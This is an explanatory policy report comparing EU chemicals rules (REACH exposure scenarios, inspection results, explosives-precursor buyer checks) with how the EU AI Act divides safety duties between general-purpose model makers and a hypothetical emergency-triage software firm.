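A weaker extractor that removed 80% would leave 40 mg, a ratio of 0.8, which is below the safe limit but twice the exposure in the scenario. If the workshop also cut gluing from eight hours a day to four, the average over the day would return to the scenario's 20 mg. Offsetting one condition with another is called scaling, and it works only if the supplier has explained which conditions the user may exchange and how to do the calculation.

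### When a use falls outside the scenario

The simplest remedy is to install the extractor. The workshop could also switch to a water-based glue or look for another supplier whose scenario fits the workshop's methods.

A user can also ask its current supplier to cover its use. *Title V Downstream Users* (2011), the part of REACH for companies that use chemicals in their work, gives every user the right to describe its use in writing, with enough detail for the supplier to assess it. For a registered substance, the supplier must respond before its next delivery or within one month of the request, whichever is later. A distributor that receives a request passes it up the supply chain.

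If the supplier concludes that it can't support the use because of the danger to health or the environment, it must give the user and ECHA its reasons in writing. The use then becomes one that the supplier advises against. The supplier can keep selling to that customer as long as it includes the reasons with the product. A request from the workshop would probably end this way, because an assessment wouldn't make 200 mg safe.

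Finally, the workshop can write its own chemical safety report. REACH requires one for any use outside the scenario's conditions and for any use the supplier advises against. A user can therefore still go ahead with a use the supplier advises against, but the user, rather than the supplier, must then show that it is safe. Under REACH, Vitek would have had to assess the safety of using Teflon in medical products, whereas DuPont's disclaimer only had it accept responsibility.

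The user can take over the supplier's findings on hazards and assess only its own conditions, perhaps following ECHA's *How to prepare a downstream user chemical safety assessment and report*. The workshop might show that good masks bring the exposure down to 20. Arguing that the limit of 50 is wrong would take much more work, because under *Annex XII General Provisions for Downstream Users to Assess Substances* (2020), a user that considers the supplier's assessment inappropriate must carry out the relevant parts itself.

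A user does not need its own report if:

- the substance does not require a safety data sheet, or the supplier did not have to write a safety report for it
- the user gets through less than one tonne of the substance a year in total
- the substance is in a mixture at a concentration below set limits
- the user needs it for product or process research and keeps the risks under control
- the user's own conditions are at least as strict as those in the scenario.

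A small user that relies on the one-tonne exemption still has to consider and control the risks, and it has to tell ECHA that it is relying on the exemption. Users that must write a report generally have to notify ECHA too, giving their name, their supplier, the substance and a brief description of the use.

From the day it receives a data sheet with the substance's registration number, the user has six months to notify ECHA and 12 months to finish the report. ECHA can therefore learn that a user is working outside its supplier's scenario well before the user has shown that doing so is safe.

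Information must also go back up the supply chain, whereas in the asbestos cases the duty to inform ran only down it. Under Article 34, any company that learns something new about a substance's hazards must tell its supplier, whatever the use. It must also report anything that casts doubt on the protective measures in the data sheet, though only for identified uses. If the workshop's staff got rashes through the recommended gloves, the workshop would have to tell its supplier, and each distributor would have to pass the report on until it reached the maker.

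### What inspectors found

In 2017, inspectors in 29 countries visited 898 companies to check whether they were following these rules. According to ECHA's *REF-5 Project Report* (2018), 18% had broken at least one of the rules inspected. The sample covered 375 substances and companies of every size, but it was not designed to represent the whole market.

About 93% of suppliers had sent out exposure scenarios where they had to. But 24% of the companies that used the chemicals said they had received none, and 92% of those companies had never asked their supplier why.

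Users almost never wrote their own safety reports. Nearly all users with scenarios said the scenarios were relevant to their work, but inspectors found that about 10% of users, roughly 36 companies, were working outside the scenarios' conditions. Only one of those companies said it had prepared a safety report for this reason. Small AI companies probably wouldn't be much more likely to volunteer for this kind of work.

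Among the mixers and distributors in the middle of the chain, 18% had received scenarios with protective measures they considered inappropriate or unnecessary, and 98% of these had told their supplier. But of the 43% who had come across a use that their supplier's sheet did not cover, 70% had not reported it.

The law may explain the difference. Article 34 requires companies to report a doubtful safety measure, and failing to do so is an infringement, whereas they have only a right to make a new use known. They also have a commercial reason not to mention an awkward use, since the supplier may advise against it. The 2% is weak evidence, though, because it comes from 45 companies that would have been admitting to an infringement.

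The contents of the scenarios were poor. While preparing material for the inspectors, ECHA looked at 50 safety reports and found wrong exposure estimates, missing scenarios and unclear protective measures. In 63% of the reports that inspectors checked, the supplier had copied the scenarios straight into the data sheet, passing any mistakes down the supply chain. And 77% of suppliers sent every customer the same annex, which in about a third of cases held more than ten scenarios. A workshop had to find the ones that applied to it, and more than a third of these annexes had no table of contents.

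Inspectors also complained about conditions that users could not check, such as the effectiveness of ventilation stated as a percentage. The invented workshop would have this problem even after buying an extractor, because it could see that the fan was turning but not whether it was removing 90% of the vapour.

The authorities responded mildly. Most of the 665 measures they took were spoken or written advice, 28 were fines, and there were no prosecutions.

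Later inspections suggest slow improvement. ECHA's *Preliminary results of enforcement project point to high rates of incompliance* reports that about 1,200 inspections in an early project found non-compliant data sheets at 52% of companies. For 2023, an ECHA announcement reproduced in Textination's *ECHA* (2024) reports that 35% of more than 2,500 data sheets were non-compliant. The first figure counts companies and the second counts sheets, so they are not strictly comparable, but ECHA also concluded that compliance had improved.

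In 2023, suppliers were again better at delivering safety data sheets than at getting the contents right. They provided a sheet in 96% of the cases that required one, but 27% of the sheets contained deficient data and 18% lacked required exposure scenarios. Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, still considered the gaps serious enough to survey companies about them for *The impact of information gaps in the supply chain on environmental exposure* (2025), which used a long-lasting toxic substance as its case study.

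### The revision that did not happen

The European Commission announced in October 2020 that it would revise REACH to improve the registration files, simplify the rules on the most dangerous substances and tighten control of imports. It has since set the revision aside, as National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports. After several delays, the Commission produced a draft in September 2025, which its own Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected. On 27 April 2026 Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that there would be no proposal, because companies needed legal certainty. C&I's *EU REACH regulation* reported that the German chemical industry association welcomed the decision and said companies needed less bureaucracy.

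The Commission now plans to make smaller changes through committees of national representatives, without reopening the whole law. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background paper for environment ministers, suggests standardising and digitising the data sheets this way. That could address some of the inspectors' complaints about format, but it would not improve bad exposure estimates.

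Imports remain a larger gap. The same paper reports that one in three substances in the imported mixtures that inspectors checked lacked the required registration. An unregistered substance has no safety report from its maker, so a user further down the supply chain has little to compare its workplace with. A European company that downloads a model from an unfamiliar foreign developer could be in the same position.

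### An exposure scenario for a triage model

The model maker and the invented triage firm could write something similar for their product. The documentation the EU AI Act requires from model makers is more like the data sheet than the scenario, which would have to describe one use in detail.

| Part of the scenario | Solvent in the workshop | Model in the triage product |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Gluing chair frames | Suggesting a place in the queue for emergency patients |
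| Working conditions | Eight hours a day | Adults only, notes in English, one named version of the model |
| Protective measures | Extractor that removes 90% of the vapour | Age and temperature at the top of each note, nurse reviews every ranking |
| Expected exposure | 20 mg per cubic metre | Dangerous errors per 1,000 seriously ill patients |
| Safe limit | 50 mg per cubic metre | None agreed |

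The REACH procedure for making a use known would suit the two companies fairly well, because neither could fill in the right-hand column alone. The firm would describe its product to the maker. The maker would then have to either test the model for that use or explain in writing, to the firm and to an authority, why it would not support it, even if its terms already said "not for medical use".

A model maker with thousands of customers would have trouble handling the number of requests. Chemical makers reduce the number of requests they get by working with trade associations, which describe their members' typical uses once for everybody. An association of medical software companies could do the same for triage, record summaries and appointment letters. This would help less with new uses, which probably need the most attention.

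Updates should be easier than in chemicals, since a maker that hosts its model could send every customer a revised scenario on the day it changed the model. Customers could also report back with little effort. The 2017 inspections suggest that they should be required to report new uses as well as faults, because a triage firm that starts selling to children's hospitals has a strong incentive not to ask whether that use is allowed.

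The bottom row of the table is harder to fill, though the arithmetic is easy with an invented limit. Suppose a health authority accepted one dangerous error per 1,000 seriously ill patients, and the model alone made four. The ratio would be 4, as in the workshop without an extractor. If nurses caught 90% of the errors, the ratio would fall to 0.4 and the product would pass.

But here the 90% depends on which errors the model makes. An extractor removes vapour at much the same rate whoever made the solvent, whereas a nurse catches the errors that look wrong. If the product puts a grey, sweating man at the back of the queue, the nurse will probably notice, but if the model has invented a healthy oxygen reading to go with a low ranking, the nurse may well accept both. A new version of the model could make fewer errors and still be more dangerous if the remaining errors were more believable.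 Multiplying the two figures works only if someone has measured what share of errors nurses catch with that version of the model.

"A nurse reviews every ranking" is the kind of condition the chemical inspectors complained about, because it gives the hospital no way to know whether the review works. The nurses' ability to catch wrong rankings can be measured, so a better scenario would require a regular test. Every few months, the firm would show the nurses 50 wrong rankings mixed in with correct ones, away from real patients. The hospital would stop using the product if the nurses caught fewer than 45 of the wrong ones.

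Setting the limit takes judgment as well as measurement. The solvent's maker could start from a dose that did no harm to animals, but a language model has no equivalent because every answer carries some chance of error. A closer parallel is a carcinogen for which scientists can't identify a harmless dose, so someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable. For triage, a public authority ought to decide, since the maker and the firm both gain from a lenient limit. The authority would also have to say whether the product should match an average nurse, a good nurse, or the hospital's own results from before it bought the software.

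Even with a limit, proving that a product met it would take a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the rate of dangerous errors is below one in 1,000, the firm would need about 3,000 seriously ill patients with no such errors. If one arrival in twenty is seriously ill, that means 60,000 visits. The Thessaloniki study, with 39,375 records, would have been too small. The firm could use old records from several hospitals, but it would have to retest the product on all of them whenever the maker replaced the model. It also couldn't learn from old records how nurses react to the rankings.

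REACH's tonnage thresholds would work badly for AI. Tonnage is a rough guide to how many people may come into contact with a chemical, and for a triage product the obvious substitute would be the number of patients. A firm with one hospital might then fall below the threshold and not have to produce the report. Its patients would face the same danger per visit as any other firm's, but it would have less money to test the product and to compensate any who are harmed.

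### Checking the buyer of explosives precursors

Exposure scenarios help only people who want to work safely, so they don't stop someone from deliberately making a bomb. The EU therefore has separate rules for explosives precursors, which are chemicals such as concentrated hydrogen peroxide that have ordinary uses but can also go into home-made explosives. These rules, set out in Regulation (EU) 2019/1148, have applied since February 2021.

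Members of the public can't buy the restricted chemicals above set concentrations, unless their country issues licences for them. Businesses can, but the seller must first ask for proof of identity from the person placing the order, the company's name, address and line of business, its VAT number if it has one, and what it wants the chemical for. The seller then judges whether that use makes sense for that kind of business. It doesn't have to repeat these checks for a regular customer within a year, unless the new order differs significantly from earlier ones.

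The seller keeps these records for 18 months. It can refuse a sale it has reason to doubt, and must report suspicious transactions, including attempted ones, within 24 hours. A seller must also tell business customers that the product is restricted, so that they know to make the same checks if they resell it.

Williams and colleagues include upstream controls on chemicals among their case studies for AI. The comparison works best for a model that could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, especially if the maker also sells a fine-tuning service that could weaken its safeguards. The maker could ask who the customer is and what the tuned model is for, and look again if the training examples didn't fit the answer, for example if a triage firm uploaded computer viruses instead of nurses' notes. Williams and colleagues warn that such rules could make makers too restrictive, which in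 practice might mean turning away small firms that are expensive to check.

Buyer checks do almost nothing to prevent honest mistakes. The triage firm would pass every check and could still sell a product that misjudges cases involving babies, so the checks would have to supplement an exposure scenario.

They also depend on the maker keeping control of the supply. A chemist who uses up a litre of peroxide has to come back for more, so the seller gets another chance to notice that something is wrong. A customer that downloads a model's weights never needs to come back and can give a copy to someone the maker has never checked.

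## How the EU decided to regulate general-purpose AI, 2021 to 2024

REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, divides safety work between the maker of a chemical and the company that uses it. The first draft of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, left nearly all the safety work to whoever decided what an AI system would be used for. Governments, members of the European Parliament and the AI industry then argued for more than two years about how much of it to assign to model makers.

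An EU law of this kind starts as a proposal from the European Commission. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, and the elected Parliament each adopt their own version, and the three institutions then negotiate a common text. By June 2023 there were three versions of the AI Act, and each divided safety duties differently between the makers of general-purpose models and the companies that adapt them.

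### The Commission ties duties to intended purpose

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021, borrowing the design from product safety law. In *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, Smuha describes the final Act as still essentially product safety legislation. The proposal placed the heaviest duties on the provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning the company that developed it and supplied it under its own name.

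Whether a system counted as high-risk depended largely on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider" (CEE Legal Matters, *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*). This definition works well for a company that sells software for sorting job applications, but a company that trains a general-purpose model has no single use to declare. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared trying to fit such models into the proposal to putting a square peg in a round hole.

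Under the 2021 draft, the invented triage firm would have been the provider of its product, and the maker of its model would have had almost no duties. A recital said that suppliers of components, including "pre-trained models", should cooperate with providers "as appropriate". But recitals only help to interpret a law, so the firm could not have relied on that sentence alone to demand the maker's test results. The outcome resembles the American ruling on Teflon, in which the company that chose the use had to find out whether the material was suitable for that use.

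### The Council replaces "intended" with "possible"

The Council had seen the proposal's gap on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT was released. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*, national officials were already discussing a French draft on the subject on 17 May 2022. That draft was written with image and speech recognition in mind. The member states' ambassadors approved the Council's final wording on 18 November, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. People often credit ChatGPT with bringing general-purpose AI into the Act, and *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024) says the EU felt pressured to change its approach by the surprising arrival of large language models in late 2022. ChatGPT probably does explain much of what Parliament did the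 next year.

On 6 December, the ministers adopted their version, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). It covered any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one, even if the customer fine-tuned it further. Such a system would have to meet the requirements for high-risk AI, and the maker would have to read any mention of intended purpose in those requirements as the system's possible high-risk uses.

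The ministers left open what this would mean in practice. The Commission was to adapt the requirements to general-purpose systems in later legislation, within 18 months of the Act taking effect. The Council of the EU noted that this would give member states the final say. Makers would assess their own compliance, without an outside inspector. They would also have to give companies building high-risk products the information those companies needed, while protecting trade secrets.

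The requirements would not apply to a maker that explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions or accompanying information. The maker would have to do so in good faith, and the exclusion would be invalid if the maker had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A maker that learned of misuse would have to take proportionate steps to prevent more of it. The clause in today's Act that lets a supplier exclude high-risk uses comes from this exemption.

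DuPont's disclaimer would probably have failed this test, since DuPont knew that Vitek was putting Teflon into people's jaws. But the test is hard to apply to a maker with thousands of customers, which always has some reason to think that one of them will ignore its terms. Read literally, the test would almost never let such a maker use the exclusion. A test of what the maker actually knew would have encouraged makers not to check whether customers followed their terms, as it does in liability law.

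The exclusion was also all or nothing, so a maker willing to support hospitals but not banks would have lost it. A maker that kept the exclusion would have left the triage firm worse off than under the Commission's draft, because the firm would have had neither permission to use the model nor help from the maker.

### Industry's case for leaving duties with the specialiser

Bitkom, a German association of more than 2,000 digital companies, replied eight days later with its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022). It opposed including general-purpose AI in the Act at all, arguing that doing so undermined the law's risk-based approach. The Act sorts AI by use, so a model that can both write a birthday poem and rank emergency patients doesn't belong in any risk category until someone chooses one of those uses.

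Cost strengthens the argument. In the earlier invented example, assessing the triage product at one hospital would have cost the maker €150,000 and the firm €20,000. If the maker did the same for 1,000 customers in different trades, it would spend €150 million and probably still do the job worse than they could. The Council's text did not necessarily require this, but nobody could be sure until the Commission had written the detailed rules. Bitkom also objected that lawmakers should not leave such a central question to administrators.

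Bitkom's fallback proposal was more of a compromise. Bitkom wanted each requirement to go to the company best suited to control the risk, which it thought companies could often arrange by contract. A maker would lose its exclusion only if it promoted its model for high-risk uses. The maker could also permit one named customer to use the model for one high-risk purpose if the customer agreed in writing to take on the maker's obligations and the maker supplied the information needed to meet them.

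This would have solved the all-or-nothing problem, and it resembles the REACH rule that lets a chemical user go beyond its supplier's exposure scenario if it does its own assessment. Giving each duty to the company that can best control the risk is also close to Calabresi's idea. But a contract won't reliably do that, because the stronger company can pass on a duty that it could perform better itself. A twelve-person firm that needed the model would probably sign whatever the maker sent, including a promise to take responsibility for training data it had never seen.

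### Parliament puts duties on the model itself

Parliament adopted its version on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). It wrote separate rules for "foundation models", which it defined as models trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, as Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* reported. Parliament did not classify these models as high-risk, but their makers would have duties whatever the models were used for.

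The European Parliament gave its reasons in the recitals of *Texts adopted* (2023). Companies can build countless products on one foundation model, but they have no control over how its maker develops it and much less bargaining power than the maker.

Numbers can also illustrate the argument about reuse. Suppose fifty companies have built medical products on a base model that sometimes invents a healthy oxygen reading. If each spends €20,000 to discover the fault, they spend €1 million in total, and none of them can correct the base model. The maker might find the fault for €100,000 and correct it for everyone. This is consistent with industry's example, which concerns faults specific to one customer's product, because all fifty products share this fault. Much of the dispute came from treating safety as a single job that one side or the other had to do.

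Under Parliament's text, a maker would have had to:

- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks it could not remove
- check its training data for bias and suitability
- achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability and security, and have independent experts help to evaluate them
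- give companies building on the model extensive documentation and understandable instructions
- register the model in an EU database.

These duties covered models that makers gave away under open licences too. A maker that hosted its model also had to keep cooperating with its customers while it offered the service, unless it handed over the trained model with detailed information about its data and development, or restricted the service so that customers could comply without help.

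The first duty was very broad and relied on foreseeability, a test the Eighth Circuit had rejected in the Teflon case. A maker can foresee that its model will invent facts, but perhaps not how a triage product will misjudge babies. The third duty would have required makers to reach "appropriate" levels of qualities that had no agreed measure yet. The European Parliament acknowledged that expertise in assessing such models was lacking and that outside auditing methods were still under development.

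### A rule against unfair contract terms

Parliament was more worried than the Council about the terms large suppliers would put in their contracts. Its Article 28a covered contracts to supply tools, services or components for high-risk AI systems. If a company imposed an unfair term on a start-up or a small or medium-sized business in such a contract, the term would not bind that business.

Some terms were unfair in every case. A supplier could not exclude its liability for deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence, remove the customer's remedies if it broke the contract, or reserve for itself the right to decide whether its documentation was good enough. It also could not pass its regulatory fines on to the customer. Other terms would be unfair if, for example, they departed grossly from good commercial practice.

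The protection applied only if the smaller company had tried and failed to negotiate the term, although the supplier had to prove that it had not imposed the term. A triage firm that accepted the maker's standard terms without first asking for a change would have had no claim, even if the maker was unlikely to agree. A term banning medical use would probably have remained binding, since it is not on the list and such terms are common. The rule would mainly have stopped makers from shifting blame, and the firm would still have needed other provisions to obtain test results or technical access.

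Parliament did include some of these. The supplier and the provider of a high-risk system had to sign a written agreement setting out what information, technical access and help the supplier would give. The Commission was to publish model contract terms that companies could use free of charge.

### France, Germany and Italy argue for self-regulation

Spain held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2023 and led the negotiations for the member states. It had made progress on a graduated approach, with stricter requirements for more powerful models, when the EU's three largest countries objected in November. Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the objection to pressure from domestic AI companies and warned that it could put the entire Act at risk. Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral were both developing foundation models at the time.

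In a joint paper, Germany, France and Italy called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). They argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology itself. Makers would publish model cards, which are short documents describing a model's abilities and limits. They would face no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv (2023). The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* described the rules as voluntary but binding on any company that signed up. The governments wanted the rules to cover small makers as well as large ones, because customers might trust a European start-up less if it were exempt.

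This was a considerable change of position. France had drafted rules on general-purpose AI for the Council in 2022. Germany had supported the Council's final text, although it also wanted improvements, as the Council of the EU's *Statement by Germany* (2022) shows.

The governments' argument fits errors that a specialiser introduces, for example by fine-tuning a triage model only on adults' notes, but not an invented oxygen reading, which comes from the model itself. A code of conduct had one advantage, since it could be revised as testing methods improved, while Parliament would have fixed its list of duties in law. But companies seem unlikely to do unpopular safety work without enforcement, given how rarely chemical users wrote their own safety reports even when REACH required them.

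AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November, warning that an Act that did not cover foundation models would be a "historic failure". The Commission offered a compromise that kept the graduated approach but, as Taylor Wessing noted, weakened the rules overall.

### The December 2023 deal

The negotiators reached agreement in December 2023, and the Act became law in 2024. It has two tiers of duties for model makers. According to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, every maker must keep technical documentation and supply information to the companies that build on its model. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must do more, including assessing and reducing that risk. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the term refers to risks specific to the most capable models.

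The main test for the upper tier is how much computation the maker used to train the model. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) gives the threshold as 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. The model's impact on the EU market can also count, according to JD Supra, and the Act presumes that impact to be high once the model has 10,000 registered business users there.

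| Proposal | Who wanted it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose systems meet adapted high-risk requirements | Council | Dropped |
| Makers can exclude high-risk uses | Council | Kept in a narrower form, which spares a supplier from handing over documentation |
| Every maker reduces foreseeable risks | Parliament | Kept only for systemic risks, and only for models in the upper tier |
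| Makers inform the companies building on their models | Council and Parliament | Kept for all makers, with exemptions for some open models |
| Codes of conduct instead of binding duties | France, Germany and Italy | Became codes of practice that help makers show they meet binding duties |
| Unfair terms do not bind small companies | Parliament | Dropped |

Sharing information was the least controversial of these ideas. Bitkom accepted it, and even the three governments' paper proposed model cards. The maker can share information with relatively little effort and without understanding triage.

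Industry largely won the argument over who should assess a high-risk use, since the company that builds the high-risk product remains responsible for that work. Teichmann explains this division partly by who has control. For example, a hospital can make sure that a person checks a model's output there, but the model's maker cannot.

Parliament's argument about shared faults succeeded only in part. A flaw in a model of any size spreads to every product built on it, but the duty to look for risks and reduce them depends mostly on the model's size. If the triage firm chooses a small model to save money, the maker must describe the model but does not have to test it for invented readings. Even in the upper tier, the duty concerns large-scale dangers, so a court or regulator might not count a fault that harms one emergency patient at a time.

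Firms like this one are most affected by the loss of the rule on unfair terms. The final Act still requires a written agreement between the supplier and the provider of a high-risk system. It also lets the EU's AI Office, a department of the Commission, recommend voluntary standard contract terms, but a large maker can decline to use them. If the maker offers the triage firm a one-sided contract, the firm will have to look for help in national contract law or find another model.

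## A high-risk product built on a general model under the EU AI Act

The AI Act now describes in some detail what help a company like the triage firm can expect from its suppliers, but the firm must wait at least another year to claim most of it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, introduced both the detail and the delay when it amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the duties of companies that supply high-risk products, partly because the technical standards they were meant to follow were late.

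### Why triage is a high-risk use

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways, and the firm's product probably qualifies under both.

Point 5(d) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers triaging emergency patients, sorting emergency calls and dispatching ambulances. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) expressly include a system that prioritises patients in an emergency department, even if it makes no formal clinical assessment. The draft excludes tools that manage appointments, identify patients or transcribe emergency calls.

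A system on the list can avoid the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasons for claiming this. The firm probably couldn't avoid the label by arguing that a nurse makes every decision, because the nurse decides after seeing the product's ranking, and ranking emergency patients is itself a listed use.

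An AI system is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, quotes the draft guidelines as saying that emergency triage systems may be medical devices and are high-risk if they meet these conditions. The lawyer Nils Lölfing told the publication that these conditions cover roughly every medical device above the lowest class.

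The deadline depends on why a system is classed as high-risk. Duties begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. If a system is both, the provider follows the product's own assessment procedure, but the article that sets the dates doesn't mention this overlap. The wording of the European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* suggests that the August 2028 date applies to a triage product that is a medical device. The guidelines were open for comment until 23 July 2026 and were still a draft in September, so a cautious firm would prepare for December 2027.

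Products already on the market when their deadline arrives are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the firm sold its first copy in early 2027, it could keep selling identical copies after the deadline. It could lose the exemption if it rents a model that the maker can withdraw at six months' notice, because replacing the model that produces the rankings would be hard to describe as a minor change. Products intended for public authorities, which may include products for public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

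The Commission can also limit the AI Act's duties for medical devices where device law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones. The articles it may limit include Article 25, which gives the firm most of its rights against its suppliers.

### What the firm must do as provider

The firm is the provider of the triage product because it develops the product and sells it under its own name, even though another company trained the underlying model. If the firm heavily fine-tunes that model, it can also become the provider of a model, under a separate test.

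Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone can also become a provider by putting their own name on somebody else's high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that told its nurses to rank patients with a general chatbot could become a provider this way, probably without realising it.

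The firm must manage the product's risks for as long as it is in use, check the quality of any training data it uses, write technical documentation, and build in automatic logging. It must give the hospital instructions and design the product so that nurses can oversee it. The product must be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. Before selling it, the firm must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements. After that, the firm must monitor the product and report serious incidents to the authorities.

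These requirements are a lot for a twelve-person firm, but the Act lets small companies simplify their technical documentation. Since the 2026 amendments, small companies with no partner or linked companies can also simplify parts of their quality management, which only the very smallest companies (microenterprises) could do before. Fines for breaking the rules on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. With a turnover of €1 million, the firm would risk at most €30,000.

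The firm can't do all of this well without the model's maker. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) examines what suppliers would have to contribute to each duty. Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to the series it belongs to, though the paper gives only Schnurr's own views.

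Testing is one of the easier duties, because the firm can test the finished product itself. But knowing how the model performed in the maker's tests would help the firm find the cause of a bad result. Keeping logs is harder, because the firm must keep the logs it controls, but if it rents the model, the maker holds any record of what happened inside the maker's service.

### What a model maker must tell its customers

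Article 53(1)(b) requires the maker of a general-purpose model to provide documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. It must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to comply with the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include:

- the tasks the model is meant to perform and the kinds of system it can go into
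- the acceptable use policy and the licence
- the model's architecture, number of parameters and release date
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and what a customer needs to integrate the model
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the maker selected and cleaned it.

This resembles a specification sheet. The annex doesn't mention error rates or known faults, so the firm would learn how long a nurse's note can be, but not necessarily how often the model invents an oxygen reading. The firm could reply that a good understanding of a model's limitations requires knowing where it fails. That seems right, but a small customer would have to persuade a supplier it depends on. Schnurr treats the standard documentation form in the EU's code of practice for model makers as a starting point and accepts that high-risk products may need more.

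Makers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use, are exempt from this duty unless the model has systemic risk. If the triage firm chose a small open model, it could inspect and test the model freely, but this article would not require the maker to tell the firm anything.

The 2026 amendments did not change Article 53. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and makers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

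### The written agreement

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and each company that supplies something used in it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. This agreement can cover triage specifically, unlike the Article 53 documentation, which is much the same for every customer.

The 2026 amendments added AI models to the article's list of AI systems, tools, services, components and processes. Schnurr, writing just before the change became law, already counted models as components, so the addition may only confirm what many readers assumed. But it does stop a maker from arguing that its model falls outside the list.

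The amendments also extended the fines described above to breaches of Article 25(2) and (4). For a model maker with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million. But the duty to reach an agreement falls on both companies. If the maker refused to sign and the firm went ahead without an agreement, the firm would apparently be in breach too, and it would have much less money for lawyers than the maker.

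Companies that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence don't need a written agreement, but this exception doesn't cover general-purpose models. The maker of a small open model could therefore owe no documentation under Article 53 and still need a written agreement with every firm that builds a high-risk product on the model. It is difficult to see how the maker could sign an agreement with a firm that downloaded the model without telling it.

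The Act does not specify what the agreement should contain, and a supplier with thousands of customers could receive many questions. Schnurr would require the supplier to answer only those necessary for a specific duty under the Act. The more the supplier's contribution affects the product's risks, the more the customer should be able to ask. Because the model produces the ranking, the firm could ask for a lot of information under this test.

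Suppose the firm asks the maker how often the model invents vital signs, whether the firm's practice cases were in the training data, and how well the model ranks patients at the city hospital. The first question bears directly on accuracy and risk management, and the maker may already have the answer. The second is awkward because the firm needs to know whether its test scores are reliable, but the maker has good commercial reasons not to reveal its training data. The firm is responsible for answering the third itself.

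Schnurr suggests that how suppliers share information should depend on how sensitive it is. They could publish general facts, share more sensitive ones with individual customers in confidence, and give the most sensitive to a regulator or an independent body. The agreement could provide for an independent tester to check the practice cases against the training data and tell the firm only whether they overlapped. Sending the information to a regulator instead of the firm is legally more doubtful, because Article 25(4) requires help for the provider.

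The agreement should also specify when the maker must volunteer information and when the firm must ask for it. The firm can't ask about a change it hasn't heard of, so the maker should announce new versions and newly discovered faults. It should also report serious incidents in other customers' products. If a triage product in another city had started inventing oxygen readings after an update, the firm would want to know that day. To investigate one patient's case, the firm would have to request records from the maker, because only the firm would know which ones it needed.

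The agreement becomes more complicated when the firm rents the model through a cloud company. Article 25(4) seems to call for a direct agreement between the firm and the model's maker, but the two may have no contract and may not know of each other. Schnurr suggests that the firm deal with the cloud company, which would then get what it needed from the maker.

That is more practical, but it relies on every company passing information along, which has been unreliable in the chemical industry. In the 2017 REACH inspections, about a quarter of the companies using chemicals said they had received no exposure scenarios. Article 25(4) also barely covers what the maker owes the cloud company, so a second contract would have to. A direct line to the maker would be safer for faults in the base model, if the maker would agree to one.

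The 2026 amendments postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 25, so the firm's right to an agreement begins on the same day as its duties. But the firm will need the maker's information months earlier to finish its risk assessment and documentation. Until the right takes effect, it can rely only on Article 53 and whatever it can negotiate with the maker.

### When a supplier rules out high-risk use

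Article 25(2) requires more specific help, but only from the original provider of an AI system. Under the Act, a model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as an interface. Schnurr notes that OpenAI supplies both a model, GPT, and a system, ChatGPT. Microsoft's Copilot is a system that uses OpenAI's model.

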